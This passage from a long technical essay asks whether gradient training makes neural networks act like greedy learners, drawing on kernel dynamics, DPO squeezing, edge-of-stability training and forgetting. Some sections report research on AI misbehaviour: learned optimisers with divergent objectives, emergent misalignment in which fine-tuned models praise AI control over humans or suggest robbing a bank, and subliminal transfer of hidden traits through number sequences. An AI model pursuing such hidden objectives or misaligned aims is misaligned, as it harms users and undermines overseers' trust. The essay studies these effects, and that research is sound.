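A theorem now covers the random procedure for networks of any depth. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples, where a smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the chance that the random network errs on a new input is at most about

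w × d × W × D / n

With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has over 9 million parameters. The proof shows that a large network can contain a small one in exponentially many slightly different ways, and these copies outnumber the settings that fit the data but generalise badly. Madhow and Wang obtain a weaker guarantee when an adversary has corrupted some labels. Their theorem explains how generalisation could occur without a clever optimiser. It doesn't show that SGD reaches the same functions as the random procedure, which is infeasible to run at this size.

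### The optimiser's own bias

Most researchers had credited the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys results on the tendency of gradient methods to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A model with two parameters shows this tendency. For the input (1, 2), it predicts w₁ + 2w₂, and the correct answer is 5. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along that line and stops at w = (1, 2), the smallest pair of parameters that fits. Guess and check could just as well return (5, 0) or (3, 1). For the new input (2, −1), these three solutions predict 0, 10 and 5, so the greedy path determines this model's predictions on unseen inputs.

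Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, give the most direct reply to the guess-and-check result. They found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from parameters between −1 and 1. Parameters that large produce large outputs, so once the labels are right, the loss is close to zero, the gradients shrink, and training nearly stops. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from this start averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With properly scaled starting parameters, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did not change. Chiang and colleagues had warned that SGD would look much better unless the comparison was limited to networks with similar training losses.

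Peleg and Hein also used SGD to continue training networks found by guessing. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Widening the networks helped SGD and did little for guessing, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Adding layers tended to hurt both methods, so that effect probably comes from the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about width with a proof. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guessing generalises poorly when the network is wide relative to its depth, and gradient descent does better.

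All of the experiments with guessing used very few examples, where the data leave the most room for the optimiser to make a difference. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to ten classes and 600 examples by estimating what guessing would find without actually guessing. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of networks finite, though astronomically large. A random walk then flipped a few weights at a time, and the algorithm made each combination of training and test accuracy less attractive the more often the walk had visited it. The size of the penalty needed to even out the visits reveals how many networks have each combination. From this they read off the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. Their smallest network gave these results:

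| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data accumulate, though in a deeper network the gap on digits grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. The conclusion also depends on how the advantage is measured. On digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that ratio the optimiser became more important. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Larger tests will be hard to run, since one estimate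 took 645 hours even though the networks were very small by current standards. Sampling ordinary networks is no easier, because the regions of good parameters have very complicated shapes, as *From Global to Local* (2025) explains.

Networks with equal test accuracy can also differ in how much they later forget, depending on how they were found. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) and then had to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled at random kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while accuracy fell to about 75% for networks trained with AdamW, a common gradient method.

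The nearest evidence from language models concerns only the last stage of training. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that adds random noise to a pretrained model's parameters, keeps the versions that do best on a task, combines their answers by majority vote, and distils the result into a single model. It reports 92.9% accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems, higher than two widely used policy gradient methods achieved with the same amount of computing. If the figure holds up, the path taken in reinforcement learning may be replaceable, but the method still started from a network trained with gradient steps.

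So on clean data, much of what a network learns comes from the data and the architecture, but the optimiser also contributes too much to ignore. The Bayesian claim also has limited bearing on greedy learners because it concerns a dataset that already exists, whereas in reinforcement learning the training path helps create the data. If the policy never tries an arm, neither random sampling nor SGD can learn anything about that arm from the data. A learner that drew a fresh network from the Bayesian distribution before every choice would explore (this is called Thompson sampling). Developers instead keep adjusting the same network, so they don't get that exploration automatically.

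### The training algorithm and the trained network

The other objection would apply even if every gradient step were perfectly greedy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the base optimiser, the algorithm that searches for good parameters, from the model it finds. Some models may themselves search through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, and stresses that its objective may differ from the one used in training. Many trained networks may contain no such search. The paper compares training to evolution, which favours whatever reproduces well now and does not plan, yet produced humans who plan ahead, for example by saving for retirement.

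A training rule determines how a network's parameters change after a batch of data, while the network turns an input into an action with its parameters held fixed. The training rule can therefore be myopic without the network being myopic, as an example with bandits shows.

Suppose that a developer has records of a UCB learner, with its bonus for neglected arms. After ten rounds, arm A has paid 5 times in 8 tries and arm B once in 2. With a common form of the bonus, √(2 ln 10 / number of tries), the scores are

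arm A: 0.625 + 0.759 = 1.384

arm B: 0.500 + 1.517 = 2.017

and the UCB learner plays B. A greedy learner with the same history plays A. Now train one network to predict the UCB learner's choices and an identical network to predict the greedy learner's, using the same loss and the same gradient steps. If both learn to predict well, and both then play new bandits with frozen parameters, one network explores and the other does not. The training rule was equally myopic in the two cases. The records made the difference.

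The same holds for the assumption of a fixed rule. Suppose arms give a reward with probability 0.7 or 0.5, each kind equally common, and a network is trained to predict the next reward from those before it. The network minimises its average loss by predicting 0.60 before any evidence and 0.65 after three rewards in a row, as Bayes' rule prescribes. It then learns about each new arm from its input, without any change to its parameters. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reviews evidence that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, often resemble Bayesian learners in this way. It adds that earlier work could not distinguish real Bayesian calculation from learned shortcuts or memorised templates, because nobody knows the correct Bayesian answer for natural language. The claim about how a trained network uses its input is logically independent of Mingard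 and colleagues' claim about SGD.

If a teacher works through the prompt instead of the training data, no gradient step occurs, so knowing the step size doesn't help predict how the network will respond.

The two-learner position rules out inferring a myopic network from a myopic training rule, but it gives little basis for predicting what the network will be like. It is consistent with a trained network that plans and with one that is as greedy as the can-collecting robot. Inferring that the network is myopic because the rule is requires a further premise, for instance that foresight never lowered the loss on any training example and that the network had not acquired it earlier. Experiments on myopic training can test such premises. The sampling view might provide another. If training favours functions that are common among random networks, and greedy behaviour is simpler than planning,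 then training may produce a greedy network wherever both fit the data. But that argument relies on the architecture and the data, and would work just as well if the gradient steps were not greedy.

### Where the positions disagree

The first two positions differ on whether the order of the training examples matters. A teacher's calculations are based on the assumption that it does, whereas the Bayesian formula contains only the set of examples. The machine-teaching experiments on linear models do not settle this, because they showed mainly that a good order speeds up learning, and a linear model with a convex loss can reach the same solution along many training paths.

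| | Greedy, fixed learner | Sampling view | Two learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update picks the best-looking option | Roughly true once many steps add up | True of a step, but has little effect on the final function | At most true of the training algorithm |
| Memory is a simple record | The current parameters serve as the record | The set of examples matters, their order hardly at all | Parameters store training; the network can also track its recent input |
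| No exploration | True apart from random sampling of actions | Says nothing about how the data arise | The network may explore even if training does not |
| Only the immediate payoff counts | True | Makes little difference once the data are given | May be true of training and false of the network |
| The rule is fixed | True, so a teacher can plan | Other rules that fit the data would give similar results | True of the parameter updates; the network may adapt in its own way |
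| Distinctive prediction | A teacher who knows the rule can steer the result by ordering the examples | Random search that fits the same data finds the same functions about as often | A network with frozen parameters can explore or plan after purely myopic training |

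## Updates: whether a gradient step acts like choosing the best-looking option

A greedy bandit learner updates the average for one arm at a time, then plays the arm with the highest average. A neural network's estimates share parameters, so correcting its answer for one input also changes its answers for others, and a gradient step moves those answers only part of the way.

### How a step on one input changes other outputs

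Suppose a model gives the output f(x) for input x, and a trainer takes one gradient step on an input u whose correct answer is y. If the loss is half the squared error, the step changes the parameters by

step size × (y − f(u)) × gradient of f(u)

where the gradient of f(u) lists how fast the output on u would rise with each parameter. For a small step, the output on another input x changes by roughly the inner product of this parameter change with x's own gradient:

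change in f(x) ≈ step size × (y − f(u)) × ⟨gradient of f(x), gradient of f(u)⟩

The last factor is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or "kernel" for short. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, and zero when they share no parameters.

A linear model with two weights, both initially zero, takes one gradient step on the input (1,0) with target 1 and step size 0.5. The output starts at 0, so the error is 1. The gradient of a linear model's output is the input, so the weights move to (0.5, 0), and the output on (1,0) rises to 0.5. The output on (1,1) also rises to 0.5, although the model was not trained on that input, because the kernel between the two inputs is 1. The output on (0,1) stays at 0.

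A table of averages fits the same formula. If each arm has its own parameter, the kernel between different arms is zero, and a step size of 1/n for an arm's n-th reward reproduces the running average exactly. The greedy learner therefore updates its averages by gradient steps. A neural network differs in its step sizes and in sharing parameters between outputs, so an update to one output can change others.

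### Greedy learners that also generalise

A defender of the comparison can reply that greedy learners need not keep a separate average for each arm. In the theory of Slivkins and colleagues, the learner knows a reward structure, meaning a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one. If it knows that two arms' average rewards add up to 1.2 and learns that one averages 0.5, it can infer that the other averages 0.7. Evidence about one arm changes the estimate of another, as it does in a network.

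The reply is correct. Both kinds of learner generalise, but by different procedures. In each round, this greedy learner finds the function in the set with the smallest total squared error on all its past data, then plays that function's best arm. A gradient step starts from the current parameters and moves part of the way towards fitting the latest batch. Suppose the input (1,0) gives a reward of 1 and then 0. A linear learner that refits to both rewards estimates 0.5. The gradient learner from the example estimates 0.5 after the first reward and 0.25 after the second.

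Repeated steps on both rewards together would also bring the gradient learner to 0.5, so in a linear model, enough training on stored data removes the difference between the two learners. But reinforcement learning usually discards its samples, which leaves no stored data to refit. The greedy learner's structure is also assumed to be correct, whereas a network's kernel comes from its architecture and earlier training and may link inputs whose right answers are unrelated.

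### When a step favours the favourite

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applies this analysis to models that output probabilities. Its formula has an extra factor because the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. The paper's first example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of 4 and also for images of 9, which look similar. That probability hardly changes for images of dissimilar digits.

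Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers, checking the probabilities of other responses every 25 updates. Rephrasings of the preferred answer became more likely at first, then less likely as the boost from shared parameters weakened and competition for probability outweighed it. Random word sequences lost probability throughout. Good answers to other training questions kept gaining probability, even when they didn't answer the question asked. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one source of hallucination, since a model may answer one question with material it learned for another.

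Training that lowers the probability of some responses can look much more like a greedy choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and raises the preferred one's probability relative to the rejected one's. An example with three responses, independent scores and a step of size 1 against the least likely response isolates the downward push.

| Response | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
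|---|---|---|---|
| Current favourite | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.90 |
| Not involved | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.09 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

The favourite gains ten points and the uninvolved response loses six, although no evidence supports either change. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that it occurs in simple classifiers and find the same pattern in language models. During DPO on a fixed set of pairs, every sampled type of response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers. Meanwhile, the combined log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

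A policy gradient step on a below-baseline reward has the same form, so it too moves probability towards the most likely response. But the effect is strongest when the penalised response is very unlikely, and a policy seldom samples such responses. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why preference training tends to work better on responses the current model has just produced. They also reduced the squeezing by first fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones more likely. After two to six passes of DPO, the resulting model's responses beat those from the usual procedure in 65% to 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 52% to 60% of those judged by Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other methods that suppress outputs, such as those for making a model forget material.

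Whether an update acts like choosing the best-looking option therefore depends on whether the trainer pushes the model towards a specified answer, as in pretraining, or away from one that is already improbable under the model.

### The kernel changes as the model learns

In a linear model the kernel depends only on the inputs, so a teacher can calculate it once. In a model with a second layer, it also depends on the weights. One example is a model with output v × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where v starts at 1 and both w's start at zero. The kernel between the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) starts at zero. Training uses (1,0) and then (0,1), each with target 1 and step size 0.5. Each step raises the output for the input being trained to 0.5 and doesn't change the other output, as in a lookup table.

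After those two steps, the kernel between the inputs is w₁ × w₂ = 0.25. If the trainer repeats the first lesson, the output on (0,1) rises from 0.5 to 0.5625. A teacher using the initial kernel would have predicted no change. The rule and the lesson are the same, but changing the parameter v now moves the outputs on both inputs in the same direction.

Theoretical work often avoids this difficulty by holding the kernel fixed. *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner whose every update is a known kernel function multiplied by a number. The teacher knows neither the step size nor the exact loss. It only has to observe the learner's current function and, in the practical version of the method, choose the input where that function is furthest from the target. For a network, a fixed kernel is a good approximation when the layers are extremely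 wide and the parameters barely move. Ren and Sutherland make the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one input on the others stays fairly stable, and they report checks that support this in their fine-tuning runs.

A teacher with full access to a network could recalculate the kernel before every step. Planning many lessons ahead is harder because each lesson changes the effect of later ones. Stone and Kraus's program for the can-collecting robot could index its plans by five numbers. A network has no comparably short summary, so the teacher would have to simulate the training.

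### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated questions. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI control over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model practically never did. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for such code for a security class, the misalignment on unrelated questions disappeared. Training on the same outputs can thus affect a model differently depending on the prompts that precede them.

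Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

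They also found the effect in reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that training used a representation the model already had. Their analysis of GPT-4o supports this. They found a direction in its internal activity associated with toxic characters in the pretraining text. Adding this direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 benign examples also removed the misalignment.

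Such spread is unsurprising under the first-order formula, because the model uses shared parameters to answer coding requests and questions about robbing banks. Calculating the size of the effect with the formula requires measurements on the particular model. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), earlier tests on two families of open models found emergent misalignment from insecure code only in the variants specialised for coding.

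Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to predict or avoid emergent misalignment. In most of their runs, misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules to find a model that learned to give risky financial advice equally well without the broader misalignment, but found no meaningful exception to this pattern. They also compared the model's internal activity on each prompt before and after training. Activity on training and test prompts shifted in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike when the activity had overlapped more before training, at least at the prompt's last token. A statistical model using only the activity before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between test questions. This is useful for prediction, but a teacher that knows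 the learner's next move can predict much more.

Some of the measured misalignment may come from fine-tuning in general. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports tests with two harmless datasets, one about aesthetic preferences and one about scatological ones. Among coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88%) and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.01% in another group's experiment with misaligned code. The comparison is loose because the results come from separate studies. Zhang and colleagues similarly found some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though the most downvoted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues' controls with correct advice show that fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Still, researchers need a benign control before they attribute low rates of misalignment to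 malicious content.

### Subliminal learning and the one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, changed a model's stated favourite animal by training it on data with no visible connection to animals. They instructed one model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a number sequence. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of answers, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting parameters. This literature calls the first model the teacher, but "source model" is clearer here because the first model doesn't choose examples to steer the second.

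Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why starting parameters could matter. Let source and student start from the same parameters. The source takes one small gradient step, d, that lowers its loss on some task. The student then takes one step towards matching the source's output on any input at all. To first order, the outputs differ by J × d, where J is the table of gradients of the outputs on that input. The student therefore moves by step size × Jᵀ × J × d, and the overlap between the two models' movements is

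⟨student's movement, d⟩ = step size × ‖J × d‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student never moves against the source's direction. If their outputs differ at all, a small enough step lowers the student's loss on the source's task.

The linear model shows both the effect and its condition. After its step on (1,0), the source has weights (0.5, 0) and outputs 0.5 on (1,1). A student starting from (0,0) imitates that output with a step size of 0.5 and moves to (0.25, 0.25). Its output on (1,0), which it was not trained on, rises from 0 to 0.25, towards the source's target of 1. A student starting from (0,2) takes the same kind of step and moves to (−0.75, 1.25). It also matches the source on (1,1), but its output on (1,0) falls from 0 to −0.75, away from the target.

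The guarantee covers one step from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't imply later steps stay aligned once the source has moved far away. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on small digit classifiers with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The source learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match the source's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, students reached an average accuracy of 55.28% on real digits. Their steps pointed slightly towards better classification 78% of the time, though the average cosine between the matching and classification gradients was only 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell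 to 10.14%, about chance, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found 75.16% accuracy with shared starting parameters and 9.52% with different ones. Their theory for many gradient steps splits the update into a part that always helps and two disturbances that they expect to average out. The experiments fit that expectation, but the theory doesn't prove it.

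The evidence for language models is less settled. Li and colleagues report that the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers naming "cat" rose from 3.1% to 91.1% after training on numbers from a source biased toward cats. With numbers from an unbiased source, the share was 2.9%. Two other studies, whose main model was also Qwen2.5-7B, found that the effect depends heavily on the training method.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added component whose capacity is set by its rank. At rank 32, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they tested without the system prompt (the standing instructions) used in training. At rank 512 the preference was 10.3%, and training all the weights produced no effect. In *Subliminal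 Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, they found transfer only when they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Plain SGD reached a similar training loss without passing on the preference. They mention other work in which SGD succeeded after tuning, but they could not replicate that result.

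These results count against the theorem fully explaining the owl experiments. The theorem covers plain gradient steps on all parameters, and the effect did not appear in these models under that kind of training. The theorem also assumes that a gradient step changed the source model, whereas the source in language-model experiments has usually only received an instruction. Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction acts like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Across 16 animals, preferences that such a vector could not produce directly also failed to transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that source and student must share the structures that turn a bias into a particular shift in the numbers, because only then can training on the numbers give the student the bias.

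The optimiser results also affect the kernel formula. Adam gives each parameter its own effective step size, so the overlap between two inputs depends on this rescaling as well as on the network. Someone who knows the parameters, the data and the nominal step size, but not the rescaling, can wrongly predict whether training on one input will change the output for another.

### Steps that raise the loss

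Calling gradient descent greedy assumes that each step improves something. But even a small step is sure to improve only the loss it was computed on. In the first linear example, if the right answer for (1,1) had been 0, the step on (1,0) would have raised the loss on (1,1) from 0 to 0.125.

A gradient step of ordinary size can also increase the loss being minimised. Suppose the loss is ½ × c × x², where c is the curvature and the minimum is at x = 0. A step of size 0.5 multiplies x by 1 − 0.5c. If c = 3, the model crosses the minimum and ends up half as far from it. If c = 5, it ends up one and a half times as far away, and the loss more than doubles. The loss rises when the curvature is greater than 2 divided by the step size, which is 4 here.

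In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using the entire training set for each step, so the steps had no sampling noise. They found that the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, commonly climbed to 2 divided by the step size and then hovered just above it. The loss then rose and fell from step to step but declined over longer periods.

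Making the valley's curvature, c, a second parameter shows why training doesn't blow up. The gradient with respect to c is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the floor, so every bounce lowers the curvature. From a start at x = 1 and c = 5, the loss goes from 2.5 to 5.3, 8.9, 7.9 and 1.5 over four steps. The bouncing has moved the model to a flatter part of the valley, where steps reduce the loss again.

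In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues used this mechanism to predict the path of training. They averaged out the oscillations to derive an equation for the smooth path underneath, which they call the central flow. For plain gradient descent, this path goes downhill as far as it can without letting the sharpness exceed the limit, and the loss along it falls steadily even while the measured loss jumps about. The equation closely matched real training runs on a variety of networks, again with every step computed from the full training set. The analysis leaves out the noise from the small batches used in large-scale training.

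So the greedy description holds better for the averaged path than for single steps, and even that path follows the loss only within a limit on sharpness set by the step size. Halving the step size doubles that limit, which may lead to a different network as well as a slower run.

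## Memory: what a gradient learner keeps of its past

A teacher planning a series of lessons has to know how much the early ones will still count at the end. The greedy bandit learner's averages give every reward from an arm equal weight, however old it is. Other learners use only a window of recent events. For example, the teammate in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) responds to the teacher's last few actions. The order of events within the window doesn't matter, and older events have no weight.

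Gradient training keeps neither kind of record.

### How the weight of old data fades

Suppose a learner estimates one number, the average reward of an arm, and its loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the estimate minus the reward, so a gradient step gives

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

With a step size of 1/n, this is the running average again. With a constant step size, each step multiplies the old estimate by (1 − step size) before adding the new reward's share. A reward followed by k others therefore has the weight

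step size × (1 − step size)ᵏ

and this weight shrinks exponentially as k grows. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, the same four rewards lead to very different estimates in different orders.

| Rewards in order | After the first | After the second | After the third | After the fourth | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

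If another arm has an estimate of 0.4, a learner that keeps plain averages prefers the first arm whether its successes came first or last, but the gradient learner prefers it only if they came last.

A smaller step size lengthens the memory. With a step size of 0.5, the last four rewards carry 94% of the weight. With a step size of 0.01, they carry about 4%, and a reward's weight takes 69 more rewards to halve.

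In this example, the learner's estimate for an arm stays the same until the learner pulls that arm again. In a network, tasks share parameters, so training on one task can alter what the network learned from another, even without new evidence about the older task.

### What the parameters do not show

Most optimisers also keep their own record of the past. Momentum, for example, adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Suppose two copies of the learner both have an estimate of 0.5, but the first estimate has just risen by 0.1 and the second has just fallen by the same amount. The next reward is 0.5, so the gradient is zero, but with a momentum fraction of 0.9 the estimates still move to 0.59 and 0.41. A teacher who can see only the current estimates would predict that neither changes.

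Adam, an adaptive optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. If two copies of a model have the same weights and the same average gradient of 0.1, but their averages of squared gradients are 1 and 0.01, the second copy moves ten times as far as the first. With the usual settings, a gradient's contribution halves in about 7 steps in the first average and about 700 in the second. The next step also depends on the current point in the step-size schedule, which is not stored in the weights either.

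The can-collecting robot has a small version of this hidden state, because its teacher needed the number of pulls as well as the averages. When a network is trained with Adam, the hidden state contains two numbers per parameter. Developers can save it alongside the weights, but an outsider with only the weights cannot calculate the next step of the original run.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

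In this literature, forgetting means a drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and under on-policy reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models per method with different settings, then compared each method's best retention at each level of success on the new task. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, a common policy gradient method, and rewarded only correct answers. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar success on the new tasks only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

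Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's output probabilities. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping only the correct samples and rescaling raises B to 0.75 and C to 0.25. This distribution has a divergence of 0.92 from the original, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. If a demonstrator always writes C, supervised training pulls the model towards a distribution with a divergence of 2.30.

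They prove that, under suitable conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradient training ends at the closest fully correct policy that the model can represent. The softmax update with independent scores departs somewhat from this result. In the example, it raises B's score three times as fast as C's, so B ends with a probability above 0.75. But even a policy that always answered B would have a divergence of only 1.20, well below the demonstrator's.

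To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions were perfect. The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. The network retained more after supervised training on the labels with the smallest possible divergence than after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the choice of target matters more than the method. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

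Two other methods tested on the chemistry task separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of penalties for mistakes. A method that trained only on the model's own correct samples behaved like GRPO, while one that used wrong answers from an outside model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from on-policy data and not from the penalties.

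Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with two model families of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the usual penalty on divergence from the original model made little difference in most of their tests. Training on fresh samples drawn once per pass through the data kept much of the benefit, but samples drawn only from the initial model were not enough. When they represented a model's behaviour by a single bell curve, however, the on-policy objective caused slightly more forgetting than the supervised one. It caused less only when the old and the new behaviour had separate curves, which they consider closer to a real language model.

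### Challenges to the on-policy explanation

The most direct challenge concerns the training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares two supervised runs that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on tool use. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use but retained 9.27 points more on earlier abilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' settings, a retuned supervised run matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

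Most of their comparisons use a different on-policy method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The model writes its own answers, and a slowly updated copy that has seen the demonstration corrects them word by word. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings for gain and retention together, the methods compared as follows, in percentage points:

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old tasks | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss on old tasks |
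|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar examination | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On-policy training kept a clear advantage on the bar examination and worked across a wider range of learning rates on all three tasks. The challenge is strongest against comparisons that use only one training recipe per method. It is weaker against Shenfeld and colleagues' main result, which came from comparing the best of many runs, though their search may have missed the gentlest supervised settings.

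The formula for a single estimate does not explain why gentler training helps. Ten steps of size 0.1 leave the old estimate with 35% of its weight, and twenty steps of size 0.05 leave it with 36%. So if a lower learning rate required proportionately more steps, it would preserve almost no more of the old estimate. The benefit must come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps the effect of large steps on shared parameters. Joshi and colleagues offer no explanation. They checked whether the distance the weights had moved or the loss on the new task could identify the runs that forgot badly, but neither could.

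Models trained with reinforcement learning also forget over longer sequences of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. With reinforcement learning (GRPO), average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured on each task just after training on it, to 48.5%, measured on all five at the end. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop of about 11 points under reinforcement learning was still large, though only about half the drop under supervised fine-tuning.

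Luo and colleagues also dispute the use of divergence on the new task as a safeguard against forgetting. They prove that a small divergence on the old tasks limits forgetting, whereas divergence on the new task is a poor guide to forgetting unless the tasks are similar. Adding the usual penalty on new-task divergence did not consistently improve final accuracy across their three model sizes. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) likewise reports that higher new-task divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation used only six runs.

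Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that which weights change matters more than the total size of the change. When they discouraged changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left final accuracy at 56.2%, about the same as with no protection.

### Replay and spare capacity

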